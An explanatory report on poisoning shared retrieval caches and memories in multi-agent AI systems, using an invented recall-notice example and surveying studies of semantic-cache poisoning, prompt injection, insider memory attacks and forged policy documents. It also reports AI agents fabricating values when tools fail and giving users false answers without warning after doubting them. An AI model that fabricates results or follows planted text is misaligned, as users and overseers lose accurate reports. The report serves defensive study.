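# Poisoning of a shared cache by a compromised retriever, and its detection by independent re-retrieval

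## What is a shared retrieval cache, and why do agents trust it?

A shared retrieval cache is a store of documents, or of answers drawn from documents, that several AI agents read so that they do not each have to fetch the same material. This saves time and money. A single program, the retriever, often both fetches the material and files it. An attacker who controls the retriever can therefore file invented text under the address of a real source, and every agent that reads that entry then relies on false information. Security researchers call planting false entries cache poisoning. The main defence against this form of poisoning is independent re-retrieval, in which a separate component fetches the named source again, by a route the retriever does not control, and compares the result with the cached text.

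### Agents and retrievers

A large language model generates text from what it learned in training and from its context, the text it is given at the time. An agent is such a model running in a loop with tools. The model requests an action, such as a web search, and ordinary software carries it out. The result is added to the context, and the model then decides what to do next. Retrieval is the part of the loop that supplies documents. In an older form, retrieval-augmented generation, software selects the passages most similar to the question and adds them to the context once. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes how the agents in the company's Research feature instead search repeatedly, basing each new search on what they have found.

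AWS's *Web Search*, the manual for a search tool on Amazon's cloud, describes the exchange between the model and the tool. The model sends a query and gets back results, each with a title, an address and a snippet. It can then request the full page at one of those addresses. The model never connects to a website itself; the tool supplies both the text and the address attached to it.

Research systems use several agents because research questions branch and a single context can hold only a limited amount. In Anthropic's system, a lead agent makes a plan and starts three to five subagents, which search in parallel, each with its own context. A separate agent adds the citations at the end. On the company's internal evaluation, Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 subagents beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. Those models are now old, so the size of the gain may not carry over. The system used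 about 15 times as many tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill) as an ordinary chat, partly because subagents duplicated work. In one early run, a subagent looked into the 2021 car-chip shortage while two others did the same research on 2025 supply chains.

Business systems tend to divide work among agents by role. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) describes a six-agent pipeline for financial documents in which a retrieval agent takes in company filings, other agents run calculations, analyse the material and check it against regulations, and an output agent comes last. Each agent has its own list of permitted tools. Restricting tools is sensible security practice because it limits the damage an agent can do, but it can also leave the analysis agent with no way to fetch a document itself.

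### What the shared stores save

The simplest shared store is a page cache, which keeps fetched pages and looks them up by address. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, examined a day's traffic from deployed agents. In an office assistant that made 4,389 page fetches, 24% of the distinct addresses came up more than once, and those addresses accounted for 64% of all fetches. A cache that kept every page for the whole day could therefore have answered roughly half the fetches. Chang and colleagues tested a ten-minute lifetime, which saved 16.5% of the total fetching time. Users would barely have noticed, because fetching took only 6% of the average session. The saving mattered more for a question-answering agent that searched the web before every reply, where search took up 52% of the average session. For that agent, a ten-minute cache of search results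 saved 27 hours of waiting in one day, or 19.3% of the total.

The ten-minute figure shows the bargain that every cache makes. A longer lifetime catches more repeats, and it serves older text.

A semantic cache looks up stored answers by meaning. It turns each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and compares it with the embeddings of earlier questions. If the similarity passes a set threshold, the cache returns the stored answer. In *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching*, Baral, Ralev and colleagues (2026) give the example of "how do I reset my password?" and "forgot login credentials", which should bring up the same answer. They cite estimates that about a third of web searches and chatbot questions repeat or resemble earlier ones. Wu, Wang and colleagues report that Azure, AWS and Alibaba have built semantic caches into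 their services, and that outsiders can poison them.

Some semantic caches store search results instead of finished answers. Ruan, Bi and colleagues (2025) built one in *Cortex* for agents whose searches cost half a US cent each and took 300 to 500 milliseconds. Their cache answered over 85% of searches on one benchmark, while a cache that required identical wording answered below 20%, and the system handled up to 3.6 times as many requests. They modeled the workload on Google Trends, so a few topics drew most of the questions, which helps any cache. In an AWS test on 63,796 chatbot questions, a cache with a very strict similarity threshold answered only 23.5% of them and cut the daily bill from $49.50 to $41.70. About 8% of the answers it served were wrong, even without an attacker.

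Matching is harder still in conversations, because the right answer depends on what came before. In *Multi-Turn Semantic Caching for Low-Cost LLM Serving*, Atalar, Beyene and colleagues (2026) found that similarity poorly predicted whether a stored reply would be suitable. They trained a cache to estimate the risk that a stored reply would be unsuitable, and it avoided 35 to 41% of the cost of generating replies.

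Longer-lived memory is a looser category. It holds what agents have noted or concluded, for hours or for months, so that they don't have to reread or rethink. *Agentic Plan Caching* (2025) stores agents' plans and adapts them to similar tasks. Across five workloads, this cut costs by 50.31% and delay by 27.28% on average while keeping 96.61% of optimal accuracy. One system reviewed in *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) rewrites each session into small dated facts and adds only a few hundred tokens to a later query. Another uses a model to extract facts from every pair of messages, so the computation needed for writing grows with the history. The important difference here is that a memory often stores a summary or an inference, which is already a step removed from any source.

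### An invented example

This report uses the same made-up example throughout. A safety regulator publishes a notice that an industrial valve is under recall. A company's retriever stores a false version of the notice under the notice's address, in which the regulator has withdrawn the recall. Two analyst agents and a writer agent read this entry. The entry expires after 24 hours and the agents together read it 10 times an hour, so one write can supply 240 readings.

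Those 240 readings are also the reason for having the cache. Chang and colleagues measured an average of 2.657 seconds per fetch, so fetching the page each time would add up to between ten and eleven minutes of waiting.

### What an entry contains, and who fills it in

Designs differ in detail, but a cache entry needs roughly five fields.

| Field | In the valve example | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
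| Lookup key | The address of the notice | The retriever |
| Text | A notice saying the regulator withdrew the recall | The retriever |
| Claimed source | The regulator's notice, named by its address | The retriever |
| Writer | The retriever's account | The cache software, if it reads the name from the login |
| Time of writing | Monday, 09:00 | The cache software, from its own clock |

In a page cache, the key and the claimed source are usually the same address, but the key in a semantic cache doesn't identify a source. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that contains a question, its embedding and an answer, with no field for a source. Memory systems can record more. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) defines a write as a writer, some content, a rule about who may see it, a position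 in time and a record of origin. *MAP-Graph* (2026) adds references to parent memories and an optional label for how far to trust the entry.

The last column of the table matters most. Good cache software can establish who wrote an entry and when. The service that Margalit and colleagues built takes an agent's identity from its login and discards any name the agent supplies for itself. In their test, all 50 four-step chains of derived memories led back to the right writers. This would not help the analysts in the valve case. They would learn, correctly, that the retriever wrote the entry at 09:00 on Monday, but they could not tell from the entry whether the regulator's page contained those words. Every field that bears on this comes from the retriever, so readers see only its description of the source.

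Even the recorded time needs care, because a page may be filed at a different time from when it was fetched. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the manual for a tool that reads pages for Claude, says that a fetch returns several items, including an address, the content and a retrieval time. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* warns that results may lack the time when the company saved a page, and advises customers not to rely on them as proof of what a page contained at a given moment.

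The less a cache entry records about its origin, the less anyone can check later. Margalit and colleagues call it "provenance collapse" when nobody can trace a memory to its writer, source system or date. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) observes that if a memory lacks a record of its sources and of how an agent transformed them, a later check can examine only the surface of the text.

### Why the readers accept it

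Agents trust the shared cache mainly in the sense that nothing in the design requires them to question it. Chang and colleagues recommend placing the cache where all agents call their tools, and they count it as an advantage that the agents' own logic doesn't have to change. A cached page therefore looks the same to an agent as a fresh one. A fresh page isn't always available, either. AWS's tool answers every page request from Amazon's stored copies, while OpenAI's *Web search* lets developers choose between the live web and saved content. An analyst that fetched each page again to be safe would lose the saving that justified the cache.

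In Classmethod's *Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information*, a developer describes how Claude reported that Slack's official documentation set a limit of 101 rows and 10,000 characters. Claude linked to the right page, but the page gave 201 rows and 20,000 characters. Claude kept repeating the old figures however often the developer switched models and asked again. The developer concluded that the most likely cause was an outdated copy in the fetch tool's cache. No attack was involved, but the valve analysts would be in the same position. They would have a correct address attached to text that the address does not serve, and asking again through the same cache would not correct the error.

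The survey *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a general problem in which one agent's output becomes another's evidence or memory, but agents with different owners have no common way to verify it. Agents within a single company share an owner and a login system, but as the table shows, this only establishes who wrote the text and doesn't verify what it says.

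### Digests and signatures

Two tools from cryptography come up constantly in proposals for fixing this.

A digest is a short string of characters that a fixed public procedure computes from a text. SHA-256, a common procedure, produces 64 characters however long the text is. The same text always yields the same digest, and changing one letter yields a completely different one. Cryptographers design these procedures so that nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same digest. Two parties can therefore confirm that they hold identical texts by comparing digests.

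A digital signature ties a text to the holder of a secret key. The signer computes it from the text's digest and the secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The check fails if the text has changed since it was signed, or if the signer used a different key.

A digest or signature is little use if the retriever produces it. The digest of the forged notice matches the forged notice, and the retriever's signature proves only that the retriever filed those words. A signature is informative when it comes from a component other than the retriever, as with a receipt, which is that component's signed record of the fetch.

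### Who is honest in this scenario

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker controls and what remains reliable. Here the retriever is compromised, either because an attacker dictates its output or because it fabricates text for another reason, such as model hallucination. The other agents, the cache software and the real source are not compromised. The retriever can choose the key, the text, the claimed source and when to write them to the cache. It cannot write under another agent's name, alter the regulator's website or tamper with anyone else's connection to it.

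Published threat models come close to this. In *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026), a single agent is malicious, either from the day it joins or because planted instructions took it over while it was running, and it cannot forge messages from the others. *How Far Does the Poison Travel?* (2026) restricts the attacker to the fields that its role may normally publish and assumes that the infrastructure is trustworthy. It also assumes that the other agents have sound credentials and settings, but not that they will interpret what they receive safely. This qualification also applies to the valve case.

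Other attackers in the literature have less access than a compromised retriever. The attacker in Zhang and colleagues' study of semantic caches sends ordinary questions and has no direct access to the storage, whereas a retriever writes to it as part of its job. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) describes an attacker who controls a web page or document that an honest system may later retrieve, and lists approved-source lists and labels of origin among the defences. Both defences fail against a compromised retriever if the retriever supplies the address, because it can attach the regulator's address to the forged notice.

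The assumption that the cache is honest is the most open to challenge. With hosted tools such as those of AWS and Anthropic, one company runs both the fetching and the cache, and a customer cannot easily tell where the boundary between them is. If an attacker controlled both, even the writer and the time in the table would be suspect. The assumption that the real source is honest matters more, because it means that anyone who can reach the source without going through the retriever can still read the true notice that the recall is in force.

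## How does a compromised retriever poison the cache?

A compromised retriever needs to write false text to the cache only once. The other components then work normally, and each step removes some of the information that would show where the text came from.

### The attack in the valve example

By 09:00 on Monday, an attacker controls the retriever's output. The retriever's login still works and identifies only the account, not who controls it, so the cache software accepts the retriever's writes as before.

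The retriever then stores the forged notice under the regulator's address, so the cache entry no longer identifies the text's actual source. The retriever may even have fetched the real page a minute earlier and discarded its text. A network log would then show a genuine visit to the regulator, which would reassure anyone who checked, because such logs usually record addresses and times but not the text returned.

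A page cache normally keeps one text per address, so the forged notice also replaces any true copy filed earlier, leaving the valve analysts no second document to compare it with. By contrast, the experiment in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) planted forged documents, in one version five of them in a store of 35 files, but left the genuine record in place so that an agent could still find the right answer.

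At 09:20 the first analyst asks for the notice, receives the false text and writes in its findings that the regulator has withdrawn the recall, citing the regulator's address. The citation names only the regulator, not the cache or the retriever that filled it. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes a related loss of source information, in which a retrieval agent fetches a legal document with its source attached, a summarising agent strips the citation, and a third agent makes a decision that nobody can trace. A reader could at least notice that missing citation, whereas the valve citation is complete but leads to a page that contradicts the claim.

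The second analyst reads the same entry at 09:40 and reaches the same finding. The writer agent now has two matching reports from agents with separate contexts, and it cannot tell that both rest on one cache entry. Suppose that each analyst had fetched the page itself, with a 5% chance of getting a false version, and that their errors were unrelated. Both would be wrong only 0.25% of the time, so their agreement would be strong evidence. If they share one entry that has a 5% chance of being false, both are wrong 5% of the time, and the second report adds no evidence.

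The falsehood can also persist after the entry expires. The forged notice expires at 09:00 on Tuesday, but the writer agent may already have stored its own conclusion based on it in the shared store, a practice known as write-back. That conclusion carries the writer agent's name and a later time, with no link to the retriever. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a study of one family of agent software, describes the general pattern, in which other agents may reuse, summarise and pass on content once one agent has accepted it. Expiry also doesn't help much while the retriever remains compromised, since the retriever can write the notice again.

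Nguyen and colleagues give the closest published description of the false write itself in another scenario. An attacker inserts a passage into a document store. The passage recommends disabling all firewalls and antivirus software, and the attacker labels it as section 42 of a security framework from NIST, the US standards agency. The system retrieves the passage for a question about security and cites NIST, and readers trust the name without opening the framework.

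Nguyen and colleagues did not measure any of this. They had a generative model propose about 1,700 threats from descriptions of agent systems, and a certified professional reviewed the results for plausibility. Their cases involving 20 agents are also untested, and the number only illustrates how far one change could reach. In one case, the agents read a shared file that tracks which documents a pipeline has already processed, and a single altered timestamp leaves all of them with gaps or duplicates in their knowledge.

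### How a retriever goes wrong

A retriever is a model plus ordinary software, and an attacker may tamper with the software. Many systems let agents look up their tools in a shared registry. Nguyen and colleagues describe an attacker who breaks into the registry and redirects requests to the attacker's own server. Zhu and colleagues list related methods, such as giving a malicious tool the same name as a trusted one, or hiding instructions in the tool description that the model reads. With a redirected tool, the model requests the regulator's page, receives the forged notice and saves it to the cache. A reviewer who later read the model's transcript would find nothing odd, because the tool did return that text.

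Instructions hidden in a page, known as prompt injection, can have the same effect even when the retriever's software is intact. The retriever might read a valve supplier's website for an unrelated task and find an instruction there for any AI agent to record that the recall is over. The model receives that text in the same context as its legitimate instructions and may follow it.

*Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) formally defines prompt injection. An attacker appends an instruction to an agent's input, and the attack succeeds if the agent's behaviour changes to include at least one tool call that the agent has no authority to make. The valve case falls outside this definition. The retriever has authority to fetch pages and write to the cache, and the forged entry needs no other call, so a permissions check would allow it. The paper's definition of poisoning a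 shared knowledge base fits better. It requires only that someone inserts an entry, that it is retrieved for a target question, and that it corrupts the output of the agents that rely on it.

How much a misled model can do depends on which part of the retriever writes text to the cache. If ordinary software copies each fetched page straight into the cache, the model can choose what to fetch but cannot reword it. If the model writes the entry itself, as it does when a system stores extracts or summaries, it can store any text under any address. This second design also allows false text into the cache without an attacker.

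Two related problems can arise without a forged source. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) describes an insider attack in which an agent solves its tasks correctly while copying planted text into a team's shared memory. A retriever can also mislead by selecting only the authentic documents that favour one answer.

### Fabrication without an attacker

The best evidence on unprovoked fabrication comes from a November 2026 experiment by Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, reported in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. They gave agents 30 multi-step tasks involving files, databases and a local web server, and made a tool fail at a chosen point. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They compared each final answer with the known correct one and counted it as fabricated if it asserted wrong or unsupported values. Over 2,100 runs with a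 planned fault, 17.3% ended in a fabricated answer. DeepSeek-V4 had the lowest rate, at 5.5%, and Llama-3.1-8B had the highest, at 25.9%.

The researchers then isolated the effect of what the failing tool returned. On 27 of the tasks, they kept the tool and the moment of failure the same and varied only the reply. They did 324 runs for each version of the reply.

| What the tool returned | Correct | Fabricated | Admitted failure or gave no result |
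|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| An explicit denial | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Partial data led to more than twice as many fabrications as a plain denial. The gap varied widely between models. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with a denial, while for Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 37% and 33%.

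"Fabricated" here covers a wide range of errors, including correct arithmetic on incomplete data. One agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because the tool had returned only half the rows. Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism "silent ingestion": the agent accepts faulty data when it first receives it and builds on it. When a tool returned partial or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs. Telling them never to invent values reduced fabrication overall, from 17.3% to 13.7%. It made no useful difference with truncated data (38% before, 40% after), since an agent that hasn't noticed the missing data has no reason to think the instruction applies.

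Something similar could easily happen with the valve notice. If the page stopped loading after a paragraph about an earlier recall that has since been withdrawn, a retriever that stores summaries could file "the regulator has withdrawn the recall" under the correct address. The entry would look exactly like the attacker's.

The experiment did not involve a shared cache, and none of the four models is among the strongest of late 2026. Its percentages come from runs in which the researchers planned a fault, so they don't measure how often a working retriever would store something false. The result on oversight may transfer better. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor, a stronger model combined with code that compared the agent's answer with what its tools had returned. It cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% for truncated data. The truncated data triggered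 no error to alert the monitor, and the wrong answers matched the data the agent had received, so detecting them would have required going back to the source.

### Corpus poisoning

Most research on poisoned retrieval assumes that the retriever has not been compromised. In corpus poisoning, the attacker plants a false document in the collection that the retriever searches. Later studies usually use PoisonedRAG, an attack by Zou and colleagues, as their point of comparison. It adds texts that rank highly for a chosen question and steer the model towards a chosen answer.

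Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested PoisonedRAG and other attacks in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Their attacker can edit the collection's sources, such as Wikipedia pages, and might try to make the system name Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI. On Natural Questions, a standard set of test questions, two versions of PoisonedRAG produced the attacker's answer 62% and 64% of the time. When the researchers added many more correct texts to the collection, those rates fell to 3% and 5%, though one of the other attacks still succeeded 20% of the time. Correct texts can crowd out false ones because the retriever passes only the highest-ranked texts to the model.

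A page cache does not have this protection, because an agent that requests the regulator's notice by its address receives only one text, however many accurate articles about the recall exist elsewhere.

The more important difference is where the false text originates. In corpus poisoning, the false document exists at the address the retriever names. In the valve example, an attacker would break into the regulator's website and edit the notice. An honest retriever would fetch the edited page and file it under the right address, so the claimed source would be the actual source. Anyone who fetched the page again would get the same false text until the edit was removed. When the retriever is compromised, the regulator's page is still correct and only the cache entry is false.

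### Outsiders who poison a semantic cache

A semantic cache stores answers to its users' questions, so a user can influence what it stores without breaking into anything. *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, NDSS security conference, 2026) demonstrates an attack in which an ordinary customer sends a question that the cache will match to a popular one, but that leads the model to a harmful answer. The cache stores that answer, and the next person to ask the popular question receives it. In one example, a parent asks whether a child can take aspirin and reads that a low dose is safe.

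The attack succeeded 88% of the time on GPTCache, the largest open-source semantic cache, and 82%, 89% and 87% on the services of AWS, Azure and Alibaba. The researchers did not know which embedding models the three companies used. An attacker has to keep checking whether the false answer is still cached and plant it again if it is gone, because GPTCache holds 1,000 entries by default and Alibaba's service deletes an entry after 10 seconds by default. Wu, Wang and colleagues accept that a busy system may push the false answer out quickly, but argue that occasional hits still mislead many people over time.

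*Cache Me, Catch You*, a second NDSS study, by Wu, Ying and colleagues, describes six kinds of attack on the caches in software that runs language models. On GPTCache, 75% of the targeted questions received poisoned answers at a realistic similarity threshold. Other attacks exploited caches whose weak fingerprints can give two different inputs the same key. Each successful attack cost much less than a dollar. The researchers reported the flaws to six suppliers. All six acknowledged them, and vLLM, GPTCache and AIBrix have adopted fixes.

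Better fingerprints cannot eliminate false matches in a semantic cache, because the cache works by treating different questions as the same. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue this in *From Similarity to Vulnerability* by contrasting embeddings with cryptographic digests. A small edit to a question transforms its digest but should hardly change its embedding. They also prove that if *h* is the share of questions that match a stored entry and *g* is the share that its answer would suit, at least 1 − *g*/*h* of the matches are wrong. For example, if an entry matches 4% of questions and its answer suits 2%, at least half of its matches are wrong. Loosening the similarity threshold raises *h* without changing *g*, which increases the minimum share of wrong matches.

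The automated attack CacheAttack made victims' questions match the attacker's entry 86% of the time. In a test on agents, where the cache stored tool calls, the figure was 90.6%, and the agents' accuracy fell sharply. In a case study, a financial agent placed an order that its user had not intended.

CacheAttack changes which stored answer a victim receives without overwriting any of them. A compromised retriever can write any entry, which undermines at least one defence. That defence, by Zhang, Yao and colleagues, blocks between 82.0% and 98.2% of poisoned entries but also rejects 5% of legitimate matches. It deletes parts of the stored question and rejects the match if what remains is closer to the new question and the deleted part seems to have shaped the stored answer. They assume that the model answers a plain version of the question correctly, so an outsider has to add something to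 get a false answer. A retriever that writes entries directly can attach a false answer to a plain question, so the method finds nothing suspicious to delete.

The same researchers regard poisoning a semantic cache as more serious than corpus poisoning, because the cache returns its stored answer directly to the user, while a poisoned document must first pass through a model. The valve notice does pass through the analysts' models, which might flag it as suspect.

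### The older case of DNS

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates a name, such as a regulator's web address, into the numerical address of a computer. Most devices send their lookups to a resolver, a server that finds the answer and stores it for a set time to reuse for all its users. In DNS cache poisoning, an attacker puts a false answer in that cache, classically by sending the resolver a forged reply before the genuine one arrives. Until the false answer expires, the resolver directs anyone who looks up that name to the attacker's machine.

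Wu, Wang and colleagues attribute this older problem to a lack of access control and verification. The valve cache has the same weakness, because one component looks up the answer and many others rely on it without checking it.

The first difference from the classic attack is who is at fault. In that attack, an outsider deceives an honest resolver. Engineers therefore made forged replies harder to pass off, for instance by having the resolver put unpredictable values in each request and reject any reply that doesn't repeat them. Such measures could stop someone from impersonating the regulator to an honest retriever, but they don't stop a compromised retriever from making up the notice. That retriever is more like a resolver whose operator deliberately gives false answers.

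A DNS answer also gives a device only an address. A browser sent to the wrong machine can still check for a certificate proving that the machine belongs to the regulator, and refuse to continue without one. The analyst gets the notice itself from the cache and never connects to the regulator's server, so this check never happens. The owner of a DNS record can also state exactly what the right answer is, but a recall notice is prose that the regulator may revise at any time, so a cached copy that differs from the live page may be forged or just old.

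## Do other agents believe what the shared store tells them?

A forged notice does harm only if the agents that read it act on it, and they could in principle detect that something is wrong. In most published experiments, they either fail to detect the problem or detect it and act on the notice anyway. No experiment has tested agents reading a page cache that a compromised retriever had filled, so the evidence comes from similar set-ups.

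### A false record from the team's own past

*When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* reports the most detailed measurements, for an insider attack called MIMPA. Three agents answered multiple-choice questions in two rounds of debate. In the second round they read each other's answers and revised their own, and the majority answer became the team's answer. The team worked through ten earlier tasks before each target question. Whenever it got a task right, the system saved the whole discussion to a shared memory. For each new question, the system gave every agent the three most similar saved discussions.

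One of the three agents was malicious. It knew the target question in advance and wanted to promote a particular wrong answer. In up to three of the earlier tasks, it answered correctly so that the system would save the discussion, and added a note for later use. The note described the target question and gave a false "correction" that applied only to questions matching the description exactly. When the target question arrived, the malicious agent told the others that the note applied.

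The researchers took 100 target questions from each of three benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, which requires multi-step reasoning; TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions; and MedMCQA, which comes from medical entrance exams. An attack counted as successful if the team had answered correctly without the attack but gave the attacker's chosen answer under it. All the agents ran on gpt-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model.

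| Condition, with the basic memory | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned record, and the attacker cites it | 32.5% | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| Poisoned record, attacker absent at the target question | 22.9% | 60.2% | 49.3% |
| No poisoned record, attacker makes the claim directly | 3.6% | 18.1% | 11.9% |

The bottom two rows are the most informative comparison. A wrong answer needs two of the three votes. An attacker who is present casts one of them and needs to persuade only one other agent. With the attacker absent, the record alone had to mislead two honest agents, yet wrong answers were three to six times as common as with the attacker present.

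One MedMCQA question concerned drugs for a patient with heart disease. When the attacker made the false claim directly, another agent rejected it and correctly named methylergometrine as the drug to avoid. When the same claim appeared in a retrieved record, an agent acknowledged the problem with methylergometrine but still chose oxytocin, following the instruction in the record.

The agents had some reason to trust the notes, because their prompt described each record as coming from a task with a "verified successful outcome". That verification covered the task's outcome but not the note. The experiment therefore measured trust in text that the system had presented as reliable.

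### When agents can work out the answer

The attack did worst on MMLU-Pro, mainly because agents often retrieved the poisoned record without giving the attacker's answer. The record reached the agents in 87% of the cases where the system had saved one, but it produced the attacker's answer in only 38% of those, compared with more than 80% on the other two benchmarks. An agent can redo a price calculation and find that the record is wrong, but it cannot derive a medical fact or the origin of a quotation in the same way.

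Agents that could work out the answer were sometimes still misled. One calculated the correct price of $4,210.78 but then chose $4,738.42 because the record's description matched the question. In a repeat of the experiment with Gemma4-31B, a larger open model from Google, the attack succeeded on 87.8% of the MMLU-Pro questions, almost as often as on the other benchmarks. But Gemma nearly always rejected the claim when the attacker made it directly. Gemma ran with its thinking mode off, which may explain part of the difference, though the study did not test this.

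The valve analysts have even less to reason from. They cannot tell whether a regulator withdrew a recall last week without looking it up, and a model trained before then cannot check the notice against its training data.

### A more selective memory and an auditor

The researchers also tried G-Memory, an existing system that organises past discussions and passes on one successful example and a few general lessons. The full attack then succeeded on 22.2%, 34.2% and 39.5% of the questions, in the same order as the table. These rates were low mainly because the poisoned record reached the agents in only 51 to 58% of cases; a page cache has no such filter. Stored text did not always beat a direct claim in this system, since on TruthfulQA the record without the attacker succeeded 13.9% of the time and the direct claim 25.3%.

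As a further defence, a separate model, gpt-5.4-mini, audited the transcripts. It gave a suspicion score to each of the three discussions in which the attacker had tried to plant the note and to the one about the target question. When an attack was counted as a failure if the auditor flagged any of the four, the success rate with the basic memory fell to 15.7% on MMLU-Pro, 45.8% on TruthfulQA and 67.2% on MedMCQA. The auditor did best where the false claim contradicted working that it could follow. On MedMCQA it flagged a planting discussion in only 3% of cases. The researchers ran it only on attacked discussions, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

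An auditor would probably do no better on the valve agents than it did on MedMCQA, because it would see a well-formed notice, a correct address and accurate summaries of the notice from two analysts.

### Direct writes and altered search results

The insider in these experiments could not write to the memory directly. Its note was saved only if the team succeeded, and other agents saw it only if a similarity search returned it. A compromised retriever writes the entry itself, under the address that readers will request. Its text also appears to come from an outside source, whereas the insider's note appeared to be part of a past success. Other experiments resemble the compromised retriever more closely in one or the other of these respects.

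In *Oracle Poisoning* (2026), Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues tested direct writes to a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. The graph described a large body of software, and coding agents consulted it through a tool. In one scenario, the researchers added a record of a function that supposedly cleaned up user input but did not exist in the code. An agent then reported that the software's exposure to a common attack appeared to be under control. When other records showed no trace of the function, the agent said that not every code change gets recorded.

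Across nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agents accepted the false data in all 269 valid trials that used directed queries. With open-ended prompts, acceptance ranged from 3% to 55%, so the user's phrasing matters a lot. Letting agents cross-check with other tools cut uncritical acceptance to between 0% and 25%, but the valve analysts may have no such tools.

The closest experiment on text that poses as an outside source is in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, where Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) rewrote real web search results to give a plausible wrong answer before the agent saw them. Fourteen models adopted the false answer 68.0% of the time on average. On questions that a model had answered correctly without searching, it switched to the false answer 56.4% of the time. Four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, adopted the false answer about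 half the time. Models adopted false answers more often for facts that change quickly, which would include the status of a recall.

Yang and colleagues found reasoning traces in which an agent questioned a result and even stated the right answer, but then gave the user the false one without a warning. A user who sees only the finished report would not learn that the agent had questioned the result.

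It remains unclear how much of this trust comes from the channel rather than the content. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, agents adopted a forged report in 85% of trials when it arrived as a subagent's tool result and in 46% when the same text arrived as a message from a peer. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 adopted a false code from a tool result but not from an earlier assistant message. When the researchers rearranged the conversation, the model adopted the code almost every time in either form. Yang and colleagues saw little difference between search results from a tool and the same text from the user. An analyst receives a cache entry as a tool result, which may make it more believable, but these studies don't establish which channels agents generally trust most.

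### Does the claimed source change belief?

A retriever can attribute its text to any source, so it matters whether a respected name makes agents more likely to believe a falsehood. *DRNoise* (2026) tested this as part of a benchmark of 100 research tasks. In one task, an agent had to find which supplier held a current safety certificate and had delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No document stated the answer, but the agent could work it out from either of two separate sets of records. The researchers then kept all the true records and added one document that named the wrong supplier.

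GPT-5.4 got 81.7% of the tasks right without the false document and 15.7% with it, averaged over three runs. To compare sources, the researchers took the 81 tasks it had solved in one clean run and presented the same false value in three ways.

| False value presented as | Tasks switched to the false value |
|---|---|
| An anonymous forum post | 44 of 81 (54.3%) |
| A trade publication's review | 68 of 81 (84.0%) |
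| An official audit report | 67 of 81 (82.7%) |

The claim persuaded the agent no more often when it was labelled official than when it came from a trade review. An anonymous forum post persuaded it less often, but its author also hedged the claim, so the tentative wording may explain some or all of the drop. The post still overturned more than half of the answers that the agent had previously got right.

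Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found that the source had a clearer effect when two equally direct claims conflicted. They gave 13 open-weight models conflicting facts about invented people, places and products, and measured how the probability of each answer changed when they added sources. The models generally preferred government sources, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. They also preferred a claim with a named source to one without. Repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse the preference.

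These results are compatible. A source's reputation can decide between two claims that are otherwise alike, while in *DRNoise* the agent had to choose between one direct answer and records it had to piece together. The regulator's name would probably help the forged notice most if an analyst also found a news article saying the recall was still in force. If the analyst has only the notice, the analyst may believe it even without the name. Repetition could also make the writer agent more likely to believe the false claim, since it reads the claim from both analysts.

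*DRNoise* also shows that true evidence in the store is not enough to prevent errors. In all 100 runs with the false document, GPT-5.4 retrieved at least one true record, but it searched less, averaging 4.5 searches instead of 7.1. In one run it had already retrieved a record showing that a supplier's shipment, due at 11:30, had arrived at 12:06, but it still named that supplier as punctual. When the researchers gave the model all the records directly, it got 91 of the 100 tasks right despite the false document.

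Telling the agent to verify its answer lowered the rate of switching from 84.0% to 69.1%. More specific instructions, which warned the agent not to rely on summaries that state an answer outright, lowered the rate to about 20%. But these instructions worked by sending the agent back to the true records, and a poisoned page cache may not contain any.

### False policies, safety classifiers and blame

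Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied false text that takes the form of a rule. Their attacker could only upload a document to a store shared by three reporting agents. The document looked like a company compliance policy and required reports to include a customer number or patient identifier that the real rules prohibited. The store also held 90 genuine documents.

The researchers tested 70 such documents and kept the 65 that made the agents break the rules more often. For 59 of those 65, the reasoning of the main model, gpt-oss-20b, cited the planted policy as its authority for including the identifier. This rate does not show how often an arbitrary forgery would work, because the researchers had already excluded the documents that had no effect. The model had also helped write many of the documents. The effect was somewhat weaker in four other small open models. In a smaller test,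 the effect lasted through all 20 simulated sessions, during which the agents also wrote their own outputs back to the store.

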